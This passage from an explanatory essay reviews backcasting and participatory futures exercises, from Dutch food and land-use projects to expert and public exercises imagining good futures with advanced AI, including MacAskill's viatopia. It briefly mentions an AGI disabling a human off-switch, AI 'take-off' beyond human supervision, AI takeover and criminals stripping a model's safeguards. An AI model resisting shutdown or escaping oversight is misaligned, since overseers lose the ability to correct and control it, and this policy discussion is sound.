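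Novel Protein Foods ran from 1993 to 1997 as part of the Sustainable Technology Development programme. The participants envisioned a Netherlands in which attractive foods from non-animal sources had replaced a substantial share of meat. Food companies were central because they would have to make and sell the products. Afterwards, researchers continued to work on the subject, and companies invested in research, developed products and brought them to market.

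Multiple Sustainable Land-use was part of the same programme and ran in the same years. Its vision was a countryside where farming shared the land with nature, recreation and water supply. The central problem was regional, because such a landscape depends on agreement about who may use which land. The project also had considerable effects, mostly in research, with less activity among companies.

Both projects also led to activities in government and among public interest groups, and to some early changes in rules and institutions. The government provided most of the money for the follow-up. But even the successful projects had led only to what Quist calls niches, small areas of new activity within a Dutch food and farming system that otherwise worked much as before.

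The third project, Sustainable Household Nutrition, had very little effect. It ran from 1998 to 2000 as part of SusHouse, an international research project, and approached food from the point of view of households. SusHouse invited consumers' and producers' representatives, researchers, officials and public interest groups to workshops. Its researchers turned the resulting ideas into scenarios for sustainable households in 2040. They then assessed the scenarios' environmental benefits and economic credibility, and whether consumers would accept them.

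Quist attributes the different outcomes partly to how the projects were organised. It helped if senior people in the participating organisations protected the project, if someone championed the vision, and if participants contributed money or a good deal of staff time. It also helped to give key participants real influence, to aim for follow-up from the start and to concentrate on a single vision. Several visions and a strong academic focus were obstacles. The SusHouse researchers thought getting results adopted was too difficult and had left it out of their method, so the lack of follow-up is not very surprising.

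This is useful advice for organisers, but three projects are too few to show which factors mattered. The household project differed from the other two in its sponsor, length, purpose and subject, and any of these might explain the result. Quist adds that outside circumstances helped or hindered each project in different ways.

He also found that individual participants readily changed how they saw a problem and its possible solutions, but groups seldom did so together. A workshop can therefore change most participants' minds without producing an agreement they will act on.

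### Ten climate projects and five cities

van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning*, compared ten projects in Africa, Europe and North America. They looked at each project's resources and setting, its process and methods, its results and its impact. In van der Voorn (2023), in *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management*, the accounts of individual cases show how much the projects varied.

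In the Breede-Overberg area of South Africa, a water agency developed a single vision and a strategy in 2009 and 2010. It held open meetings in six zones and helped poor black farmers take part, as the country's water law required. The minister endorsed the strategy in July 2011, and the agency received money and legal powers to carry it out. In New Orleans, by contrast, a committee connected with a private think tank met twice in the summer of 2010, with only its own members taking part. It produced 39 goals for water management but no paths to reach them, and had limited effect on city and state policy.

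Wide participation and worked-out paths may have helped get the South African plan adopted, but the agency behind it was also a public body with a legal duty to produce a strategy, while the New Orleans committee could only make suggestions. The plan might have been adopted even if a few experts had written it on their own.

Two Swedish municipalities got a more modest benefit in 2013. Civil servants there described five versions of a community fully adapted to climate change. They did not develop full paths to these futures, but they identified the outside decision-makers they depended on and would have to persuade.

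Van der Voorn also cites Nalau and Cobb's review of visioning in climate adaptation, which found some unwelcome effects. Some participants became anxious when the time horizon extended beyond their expected lifetimes, and some came to think adaptation was less necessary. Organisers who measure only enthusiasm at the end of a workshop would miss these effects.

In *Participative backcasting*, Carlsson-Kanyama, Dreborg and colleagues (2008) worked with local participants in five European cities on household consumption in a sustainable city. Ratings were highest for the quality of the process and lower for the reliability of its results. The same ideas were popular across the cities, including local and organic food, more greenery, better public transport, and more walking and cycling. Many Europeans may want similar things, or similar people may have come to the workshops. Carlsson-Kanyama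 and colleagues recommended recruiting participants from more varied backgrounds and finding better ways to help them think freely when imagining themselves in the future. Most of the popular ideas were already familiar in 2008, which suggests that people can enjoy a workshop without imagining a future very different from the present.

### What these studies cannot show

None of these studies compared the projects with similar places or industries that had not used backcasting. Dutch companies might have developed meat substitutes anyway. In 1996, while Novel Protein Foods was under way, the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably infected people, which gave Europeans a strong reason to eat less beef. Quist could show that people and ideas from the project turned up in later activities, but not how much of that activity would have happened without it.

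Projects with follow-up are also easier to trace. A new product or research programme leaves reports and people willing to discuss it, while a failed project may leave few records and participants who have changed jobs. Quist reduced this problem by including a project that had achieved little. The ten climate projects raise a greater concern, because van der Voorn and colleagues chose cases in which they had been involved, and the researchers who knew each project best assessed it. They discussed the results with one another, but they shared an interest in the method. Quist had also worked on meat alternatives and run the household project, but he does not seem to have favoured his own work, since he reported that the household project had led to almost nothing.

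A better test would be to list all the towns that apply for help with a long-term plan, randomly choose which use backcasting, and look at every town ten years later. This would be slow and expensive, but a national programme that already pays for such plans could do it.

Even a good comparison of this kind would measure only whether people acted on the vision. Quist counts new research, products, policies and networks, and a well-funded project with a harmful vision could produce all four. To find out whether people's lives improved, researchers would need the value criteria and indicators that the projects were supposed to serve.

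### Surprises and fixed goals

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended "muddling through", his term for taking small steps and adjusting to the results. This approach is attractive when nobody understands a system well enough to predict what it will look like in 2050. The county that trains 30 crews to fit heat pumps may find in 2035 that there is a cheaper and cleaner technology, which people may not have looked for because they were focused on the vision.

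Muddling through has the opposite weakness. If the county replaces each worn-out gas boiler with a slightly better one, each step is sensible, but the county still burns gas in 2050. Small steps work best when gradual improvement can lead to a good outcome, and Dreborg assumed it could not.

One response is to combine backcasting with exploratory scenarios, which Kok (2011) reports that several researchers have tried. The county could test its plan for heat pumps against one future in which electricity is very expensive and another in which half the young people move away. If the plan fails in either, the county can prepare an alternative before it needs one.

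van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach (2026), in *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management*, build this flexibility into the method. They want planners to develop several paths and to identify tipping points, the conditions under which a path stops working. A sea wall, for instance, may protect a town until the sea has risen by half a metre. The town can decide now that once the rise reaches 30 centimetres it will start moving houses inland. They also describe a form of learning in which experience leads people to change the goal itself.

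This handles surprises about means well, because a town that switches from a wall to moving its houses still wants its people to be safe. Surprises about ends are harder to deal with. The residents may find they would rather accept some floods than leave the shore, and measuring a tipping point in centimetres won't detect that. Quist found that visions changed as people joined and left the networks around them, so goals are not fixed in practice. But new members with money can also change a goal to suit themselves, and the people who wrote the original vision may never hear of it.

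Getting a vision adopted also conflicts with keeping it open to revision. Quist's successful projects tended to have a single vision, a committed champion and protection from senior people. If the vision turned out to be wrong, the champion and senior supporters would be the most embarrassed, and the companies that had invested in it would lose money. Transition management, a related Dutch approach, works with several visions at once. That makes it easier to change course, but if Quist is right about the value of a single vision, it may also make action less likely.

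On the other hand, if a county can change its goal whenever progress is slow, it hardly has a goal. It can avoid both dangers by writing down in advance what would justify a change and who may decide on it. For example, if workers are fitting fewer than 600 heat pumps a year by 2032, officials could switch to shared heat networks on their own authority. If the only way to meet the deadline is to let poor households' bills rise, the decision should go back to the people who set the goal.

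## What people have asked for from advanced AI

Since 2022, several organisations have used the methods of futures studies to describe a good future with advanced AI. They mostly asked experts and volunteers, and none asked a random sample of the public, so their results show what some well-informed people wish for rather than what humanity wants. The results also show what happens to those wishes when somebody has to turn them into a plan.

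In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works largely on risks from powerful technologies, ran a *Worldbuilding competition*. It asked teams to invent a good world in 2045 with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as a person at every task. Each team wrote a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year, two short stories about a day in 2045, and answers to set questions, such as how their world had avoided an AI arms race. Teams also had to supply a piece of art, music or video.

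In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, another American non-profit, published AI Pathways. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, wrote two scenarios and revised them after several rounds of comments. One scenario describes a world that relies on "Tool AI", powerful systems that people control and that have little freedom to act on their own. The other describes "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which many separate groups develop technology and prioritise the kinds that protect people.

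The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) covers the second phase of a longer study. In the first phase, researchers collected 55 experts' answers to 22 questions. In the second, they ran a six-week online Delphi study in which panellists could read one another's comments and change their own. The panel rated 41 possible requirements and five models of global governance. Five authors then wrote scenarios that range from failure to success. The Millennium Project (2026) released the full report in August.

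The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, set up an Expert Group on AI Futures to advise governments. Its members described desirable and undesirable futures, explored what might lead to each, and answered a survey. They identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and planned a report on the ten most important of each (OECD, 2024).

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on AI that anyone may use, study, change and share. The US National Science Foundation funded it, with help from Mozilla. Groups of seven to nine people imagined the world they wanted to live in ten years later, worked backward to actions that could lead there, and listed questions for researchers.

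| Exercise | Who took part | How they came to take part | Year imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding contest | 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries | Anyone could enter | 2045 |
| AI Pathways | Two authors and 26 named contributors | The project asked them | 2035 |
| AGI governance study | 55 experts, then 229 panellists | Branches and contacts recruited the panel | 2035 |
| OECD expert group | About 70 experts | They belonged to the group | 2040 |
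| Open-source AI workshop | 75 people registered | Organisers invited them, some after a nomination | Ten years ahead |

The number of OECD experts and their horizon come from PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*.

### Who took part

The Future of Life Institute's contest was the most open of the five, but its entrants were self-selected and needed plenty of spare time. When the institute announced it online, one reader who had thought of entering doubted they could make a decent piece of art in time.

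The open-source workshop had the opposite problem. Its organisers looked for people with experience of open-source projects, or of AI and equality, human rights or sustainability. This was likely to attract informed participants, but also people who already valued openness. Of the 75 who registered, 41 worked mainly in academia, 11 in industry and seven in government. Most lived in the United States, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

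Some published figures make participation look wider than it was. In the Millennium Project's Delphi study, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, but only 229 answered at least one question. Yet the project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes 335 people as having assessed the proposals. The press release of August 2026 also refers to interviews with 55 leading thinkers. The Millennium Project (2023) had counted about 25 interviews and explained that it had taken some of the other experts' views from statements they had made online. Those statements may be accurate, but the experts were not answering the 22 questions when they made them.

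Three of the five exercises also have links to the Future of Life Institute. The institute ran the contest, and The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) names it as a funder of the study's first phase. The institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists AI Pathways as a sub-project, and Anthony Aguirre of the institute helped run the contest and contributed to the Tool AI scenario. Any agreement among these three exercises is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

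Imagining the Digital Future's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) drew replies from 301 experts in the winter of 2024–25, more than the number of panellists in any of these exercises. Most expected AI to change people's abilities and behaviour deeply or dramatically within ten years. These forecasts don't show what the experts want, since an expert who expects people to think less for themselves in 2035 may dread that change.

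### What the organisers had already decided

Entrants in the Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding Contest had to assume that 2045 was peaceful, so they did not have to show that it could be. In the assumed world, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and the future looked bright. In the institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre admits some tension between machines that can do most jobs and a world that still looks fairly familiar. He thought that explaining how this had come about was part of the entrants' task.

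Several readers of the announcement thought the task impossible. They expected AGI to upset the balance of power, and some thought it would lead to far more capable systems within a year or two. Aguirre replied that the organisers had wanted to vary one thing at a time, and that a slower transition was possible.

Another reader made a more useful criticism, comparing the contest to asking in January 2020 for hopeful stories about the coming pandemic. The writers would have imagined a milder virus, better masks and a more obedient public, and a government that planned around those stories would have chosen bad policies. The reader advised contestants to be realistic about what nobody can control, such as how hard it is to make AI safe, and optimistic about what people do. A very difficult plan can still be worth aiming for, unless it depends on the problem being easier than it is.

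At least one contestant shared this worry, saying on a Future of Life Institute podcast that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it does in their own story and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

RAND (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop where participants combined backcasting from a hopeful future with AI and lessons from history. This combination is promising for the contestants' problem, since history offers many examples of earlier technologies disrupting societies before people adapted to them.

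The Millennium Project's questions also presupposed a United Nations agency for AGI. Panellists had to rate the agency's features before they reached the questions about which model of governance would work. One panellist wrote that they believed more in private competition than in regulation, and asked who would regulate the regulators. Someone with that view can give every feature a low mark, but a low mark for "unscheduled inspections" doesn't show whether the panellist wants a different kind of inspection or no agency at all.

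The workshop's question was much less restrictive, since participants could describe any world they wanted and AI's part in it. But the event was about openness in AI, so it is not surprising that participants called openness a foundation of that world. AI Pathways leaves the final choice to its readers, but only between two futures that its organisers selected.

### The wishes that recur

Shared prosperity appears in nearly every exercise. The workshop's participants wanted everyone to have the resources for a dignified life and wanted AI to help redistribute power as well as wealth. AI Pathways includes public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and robots, and pay dividends to citizens. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) lists higher productivity among its priority benefits and greater inequality and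 poverty among its priority risks.

Better health also recurs, though often because an organiser brought it up. Contestants had to state the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent in their world. The executive summary of the Millennium Project's report lists medicine and longevity among the areas where well-managed AGI could bring great advances. At the workshop, health care was one of several uses given for open models. Hardly anyone objects to longer lives, so the wish is probably genuine, but these exercises show little about what people would give up for it.

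The wish for human or democratic control has better evidence behind it, because the Delphi panel rated specific rules. The table shows the share of panellists who rated each rule 9 or 10 out of 10.

| Proposed rule | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable an off-switch that people control | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% |
| Nobody may use subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate people | 68% |
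| The developer must prove safety before getting a licence | 57% |
| A UN agency may look at an AGI's code at random to review its ethics | 40% |
| Authorities can intercept chips and electricity for serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Software inside every AGI lets authorities audit it continuously | 29% |

Support was generally higher for limits on what an AGI may do than for the powers needed to enforce them. People who agree that machines should not deceive anyone can still distrust the people who would inspect them. Even the off-switch had critics, including one panellist who warned that turning off an AGI could itself be destructive and that an attacker or a careless operator might trigger the switch.

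The workshop's participants also wanted AI to strengthen friendships and communities rather than replace them. But the Millennium Project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* finds little in-depth research on how AGI would affect social bonds, apart from its effects on unemployment.

### Fast cures or more time for safety

People who want both rapid cures and safe AI may disagree when making AI safe would delay the cures. This conflict is smaller in the Tool AI scenario, which assumes that controllable systems could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred such a future, at least for the near term.

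This surprised a reader, because only one of 39 people in the reader's own poll on an online forum had voted to ban AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The announcement's author answered that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as a temporary solution that would give society time to prepare and leave AGI possible later, and that they might have reacted very differently to a proposal to keep it forever. The experts therefore agreed on a delay but not on its length. Companies have since put AI agents into wide use, so a government that wanted only tools would now have to restrict products that people already rely on.

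A calculation with invented figures shows why the length of a delay matters. Suppose AGI would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year. A five-year delay would then lose 500,000 lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by one in a thousand, it saves 8 million lives on average, far more than it loses. If it lowers the chance by only one in 100,000, it saves 80,000, fewer than it loses. Two people who value cures and safety equally could therefore disagree about the delay because they estimate that probability differently, and none of the exercises asked participants to state their estimate.

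The Delphi panel had a similar dispute about how strict rules should be. One panellist thought it best to be very restrictive at first and discuss flexibility later. Another wrote, "Regulate it, but don't strangle it." Both could have given high marks to proof of safety, but they would have disagreed about how much proof a developer should have to provide.

### Open models and their misuse

The workshop's groups largely agreed on the world they wanted, but contradictions appeared when they planned how to get there. One group listed both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities".

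Other participants wanted legal protection for developers who release open models, while some wanted developers to pay for harm they could have foreseen. Suppose a developer releases a model that helps rural clinics diagnose diseases, and criminals adapt it to write convincing letters to frightened patients. A fully protected developer would owe the victims nothing. Liability may get them compensation, but the developer may then keep its next model closed, and the clinics would have to do without it.

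Smith and colleagues found most of these contradictions by comparing the proposals after the workshop. Few had come up as open arguments during it, so some participants may not have known that they disagreed. The researcher who led the analysis had helped to lead the workshop, and the co-authors she discussed the analysis with had taken part. They knew what people had meant by hastily written sticky notes, but an outsider might have sorted the notes differently.

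The organisers did not aim for consensus, because they feared it would suppress minority views. They regard the remaining tensions as productive, which is reasonable for a first workshop. But they observe that large companies benefit from the lack of agreement, since a company can find a respectable value to justify almost any degree of openness. They group the plan's actions under eight headings, such as public computing centres and rules for government purchases, but give no dates or order of priority. As in many backcasting projects that Quist studied, the least developed part is working back from the vision to the present.

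### Who should be in control

Wanting democratic control does not settle who should exercise it. The Delphi panel rated five models of global governance, and none was far ahead. The highest rated was a body that brings together governments, companies and others, with the help of narrow AI systems; 51 per cent of panellists rated its effectiveness high or very high. A UN agency working with other international bodies got 47 per cent. An AGI that emerges from many developers working separately and that nobody owns got 45 per cent, and a plan to put the most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision got 42 per cent.

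The last two models are similarly popular, though their methods are nearly opposite. Panellists rated each model separately, so some may have thought either would work. But a government could not fully carry out both, because one would keep chips in a few supervised centres and the other would make them available to developers everywhere.

The Future of Life Institute describes two worlds from the contest that differ in a similar way. In *Core Central*, a second-prize winner by a team of seven academics, governance is based on one central AGI system. In *To Light*, tests reveal what AI systems really intend before anyone releases them. *Core Central* therefore depends on the quality of one system, while *To Light* depends on people's ability to inspect many. The contest awarded prizes for good worlds without requiring anyone to choose which one to build.

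Accountability can also conflict with privacy. A third of the Delphi panel gave 9 or 10 to a rule that users keep a log of what an AGI does, like an aeroplane's flight recorder. One panellist pointed out that crashes were much harder to explain before aeroplanes carried recorders. Another thought the logs would invite privacy violations, which is a fair objection when they contain people's medical questions.

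Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a two-day meeting in Washington of 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. They worked back from two scenarios to look for steps worth taking in 2026 whichever one came about. Participants showed fairly clear support for using taxes and government purchases to share the gains from AI, but disagreed sharply about how to pay for this.

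### Five scenarios without a preferred future

Exploratory scenarios can show the possible downsides of fulfilling such wishes. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The scenarios are placed on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how far a few developers dominate it, neither of which measures how good a future is.

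In "The Plateau", progress slows and open models spread. The story then has two possible endings. In one, AI stays limited and by 2029 is a cheap, ordinary tool. In the other, a company makes a breakthrough and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards against misuse. In December 2027 researchers remove the safeguards, and criminals use the model to attack shops, transport firms and town governments. Governments ban the publication of large models, and small firms have to buy protection from companies with closed models.

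"Big AI" begins with the opposite policy. After a series of crises over faked videos, the United States moves to restrict open models. A few companies come to control the systems everybody uses, and in one ending even governments cannot challenge them.

These stories clarify the workshop's dispute. Wide access does little harm in the first ending because the models are not very capable, but great harm in the second, where they are. Supporters of open models therefore have to say up to what level of capability, while those who want to close them must explain who will restrain the companies that remain. In "Diplomacy", as AI World summarises it, countries cooperate on safety, but innovation slows and the agreement is hard to enforce. The other two scenarios are an arms race between the United States and China, and a "Take-off" in which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can supervise.

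Planners can also check exploratory scenarios against events, whereas no event could refute the workshop's wish for shared prosperity. In the scenario "The Plateau", progress has largely stalled by late 2026, and AI agents still lose track of long tasks. But agents now often complete day-long software tasks, so planners should give this scenario much less weight than in 2025.

The scenarios are not entirely neutral, since their authors called the two endings of "The Plateau" "A Bright Winter" and "Decentralised Mayhem". The think tank also drew a stronger conclusion than scenarios can support. Centre for Future Generations' *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* points out that all five scenarios involve great change. That does not make a future with little change impossible, because the authors chose which scenarios to include.

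### Whether anyone decided differently

The sponsors mostly describe effects on what people discuss. The Future of Life Institute wanted the contest to give it ideas for its policy work, and said that several of its policy initiatives had come out of an earlier worldbuilding event in 2019. That event did influence policy work, but at an organisation that already believed in the method.

The Millennium Project received more official attention. The Project says the study led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, to ask the Project's director, Jerome Glenn, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote a report that is not binding on governments.

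The OECD group had the most direct route to governments. OECD (2025) records that its scenarios were a key input to a meeting of the organisation's Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance. It is harder to trace what the officials at that meeting did with them. The expert group's sessions on the survey's early results were held under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what (OECD, *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary*, 2024). The rule helps officials to speak frankly, but it prevents outsiders from learning who wanted a benefit on the list and who objected.

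Exploratory scenarios fit more easily into routine government work because officials can use them without first agreeing on a goal. In Britain, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers every department the same set of futures to test its policies against. A department can find out, for example, that its plan for retraining workers would fail if AI advanced quickly, but it would still have to decide what the retraining should achieve.

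## What kind of goal suits a transition to advanced AI

Suppose a government expects AI to take over most paid work within 20 years and wants to prepare. It could choose any of four kinds of goal:

- **A described end state.** In 2046 everyone works ten hours a week and lives mainly on a share of the profits from AI.
- **A waypoint**, an intermediate condition that leaves good futures within reach. In 2046 the country is safe and well off, and its people can still change their minds about how to live.
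- **A fair process.** Everyone affected has an equal say in how to share the gains, whatever they decide.
- **The removal of urgent problems one at a time.** This year the government helps translators who have lost their jobs, and next year it turns to whatever is then most pressing.

### A described end state

People can picture an end state, so they can also criticise it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a world in which powerful AI has gone well. He includes many details because he thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and that people must decide which changes they want from AGI. He proposes a humbler utopianism that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. A planner can also work back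 from an end state, such as a ten-hour working week, to this year's budget, which is much harder to do from a goal like "keep our options open".

The main objection to aiming for an ideal society is that people have been bad at describing one. William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought raises this objection in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the essay that sets out his idea of viatopia. He writes that every generation has had people who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. Plato's ideal city, for example, censored poetry and kept its ruling class from knowing their own children. Plato could not build his city, but a government with advanced AI might be able to build its own ideal society and train the systems that run it to prevent change.

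### One problem at a time

The opposite approach is to find the worst problems in the present society and fix them in turn, without a picture of the ideal one. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea "protopia".

Piecemeal reform, like a list of disasters to avoid, requires little agreement about the good life. Reformers can also check whether each change worked. If the government pays unemployed translators to retrain, it can find out within two years how many have jobs.

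Reforms of this kind can add up to a good deal of protection. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen as saying that societies dealt with fire through materials, surveillance and institutions, not by making matches safe. On this view, a government should worry more about making hospitals, banks and power stations hard to damage and less about perfecting each AI system. That would help even if somebody released a dangerous system on purpose. But cities learned what to put in their fire codes from fires they survived, and they may not survive every failure of advanced AI.

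MacAskill objects that piecemeal reformers have no way to rank problems when many arrive together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what might happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. The challenges they list include AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentrated power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Problems can also call for opposite policies, such as when people want both rapid cures and more time to make AI safe.

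Rob Wiblin, the interviewer on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gave MacAskill a good reply. He said that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is an urgent problem too. A piecemeal reformer could compare expected deaths, as in the calculation about delaying AGI. But that comparison would not help against a regime that used AI to make itself permanent without killing anyone. Its citizens could be as contented as Orwell's, and would then give the reformer no complaint to act on.

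### A fair process

People may accept a result they dislike if they had a proper say in it. A fair process also suits a society that does not know which future is best, since nobody has to settle that before starting. Some supporters also favor it because they think it is wrong for anyone to impose their values on others, even if those values are correct.

But a fair process can produce a terrible result. Suppose digital minds turn out to be conscious, and citizens vote, after a free and honest debate, to treat them as property. The result would be disastrous for the digital minds, who had no vote, even though the process was fair to everyone who took part. Giving digital minds the vote is also risky, because they could multiply quickly, outnumber people and end up controlling society. Whoever designs the process therefore has to decide who counts before anyone can vote, and has to justify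 that decision by something other than the fairness of the process.

Another version of the idea gives the deliberation to AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a powerful system works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of such proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, the system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and would stop if it found no agreement. This would avoid the haste and ignorance of a real vote, but people would have no straightforward way to check that the answer was what they would have wanted.

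### MacAskill's viatopia

Viatopia is MacAskill's name for a waypoint, from the Latin *via*, "by way of". He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness. They do not know where they should end up, but they know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

His formal definition starts with a *best feasible outcome*, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. This is roughly the best of 10,000 equally likely futures. A *viatopia* is then a society whose expected value is at least half the value of getting a best feasible outcome for certain. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

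Let a best feasible outcome be worth 100 and extinction 0, and compare three invented societies:

| Society | Possible futures | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome federation | 50% chance of 90, 40% of 30, 10% of extinction | 57 | Yes |
| Contented dynasty | 40 for certain | 40 | No |
| Reckless pioneers | 55% chance of 100, 45% of extinction | 55 | Yes |

The dynasty may be much more pleasant to live in than the federation, but it doesn't qualify as a viatopia because it will never become much better. The pioneers do qualify, even though they will probably either do wonderfully or all die. MacAskill presumably wouldn't aim for their society, since he elsewhere lists very low catastrophic risk as something a viatopia could have. For people who reject numerical values, he offers another definition, in which a viatopia has a very high chance of a near-best outcome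 and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. Neither the pioneers nor the federation would meet this definition, the federation because it has only an even chance of doing very well.

He uses "outcome" to mean the whole history of a society, including how it reached its eventual state. So someone who thinks a benevolent dictator's seizure of power spoils everything that follows can give that history a low value.

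Nobody can calculate these figures for a real country, so MacAskill also suggests what a viatopia might contain. He borrows from the American philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods" that a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's *societal primary goods* are things that would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for:

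- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

Because a society with all five might still steer badly, he adds conditions for steering well: many futures stay possible, people are able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments win over time, decisions help people get what they value, and the arrangement is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional.

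### The long reflection and Nozick's communities

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted the *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia. The reflection might not have to be long, because advanced AI could do a lot of thinking in a short time.

In the long reflection, humanity would make itself safe first and take its largest irreversible decisions afterwards. But *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that becoming safe may require such decisions, for instance about world government or who may settle space. If every country has to give up its most powerful AI systems to a world authority before the reflection can begin, that authority will be in a strong position to decide the reflection's outcome. Somebody also has to decide when humanity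 has reflected enough.

Another possible viatopia is the framework Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which many communities pursue their own ideas of the good life, people may leave any of them, and no community may impose its vision on the rest. MacAskill has a similar idea, which he calls a morally exploratory world, and he hopes that free choice would lead the best societies to win out. Someone could value such a framework for its own sake and want it to last forever, but MacAskill sees it as a way to find something better.

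The right to leave protects people only if it is enforced. If a community with far more capable AI systems refuses to let people go, some authority has to be able to overrule it, and nobody can leave that authority. The right is even harder to protect for digital minds, because their makers could design them never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going. People may also choose a society because it is rich or entertaining rather than good, so the communities that grow fastest are not necessarily the best.

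### Why the best futures may be hard to reach

Whether a waypoint is worth pursuing depends partly on how easily humanity could reach a very good future without one. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates the stakes with rough numbers. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the average future after that is only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent), which is 36 times as much.

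The figure of 10 per cent seems very low, and he and Fin Moorhouse give a separate argument for something like it. They begin with what they call common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people live happily and almost entirely as they like, without war, and with very little suffering among animals. They then list mistakes that could spoil it without anyone complaining:

- People might own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should.
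- They might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who have no friendships or knowledge, although these are part of a good life. Or they might prize friendship and knowledge when only happiness matters.
- Whoever reaches other star systems first might keep their resources forever.
- People might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a future's value may be more like the product of several factors than their sum, so that one bad mistake would lose most of it. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The product is 0.59. If one score falls to 0.1, the average is still 0.74 but the product drops to 0.07. By contrast, the equation in the Bariloche model wrongly allowed plenty of housing to make up for starvation.

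They then suppose that each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A future's score is the product of the five factors, which averages 0.03. Scores are 0.034 at the 75th percentile and 0.48 at the 99.9th, so three-quarters of futures in this model are less than a fourteenth as good as a nearly best one.

This toy model shows that a narrow target is possible, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the average product would be 0.24 instead of 0.03. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, since a society thoughtful enough to treat digital minds well would probably make fewer of the other mistakes.

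They argue more systematically by going through different ways of measuring value. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a perfect civilisation that fills the Milky Way still achieves almost none of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A view that sets an upper limit on how much good is possible can avoid this result. But if that view totals good and bad things separately, a civilisation spread across every reachable star could lose half its value by putting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use. They find only a small family of views on which many futures come close to the best, and they consider those views implausible for other reasons.

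Conclusions like these may discredit the measures of value that lead to them. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Hardly anyone would take that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and add that taking a gamble on other people's behalf can be wrong even if it has the higher value.

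They also compare two plans for someone unsure which moral view is right. The cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. One way of combining the moral views makes the ambitious plan far worse than extinction, while another makes it much better than the cautious plan. A government could therefore accept their whole argument and still not know how much risk to take.

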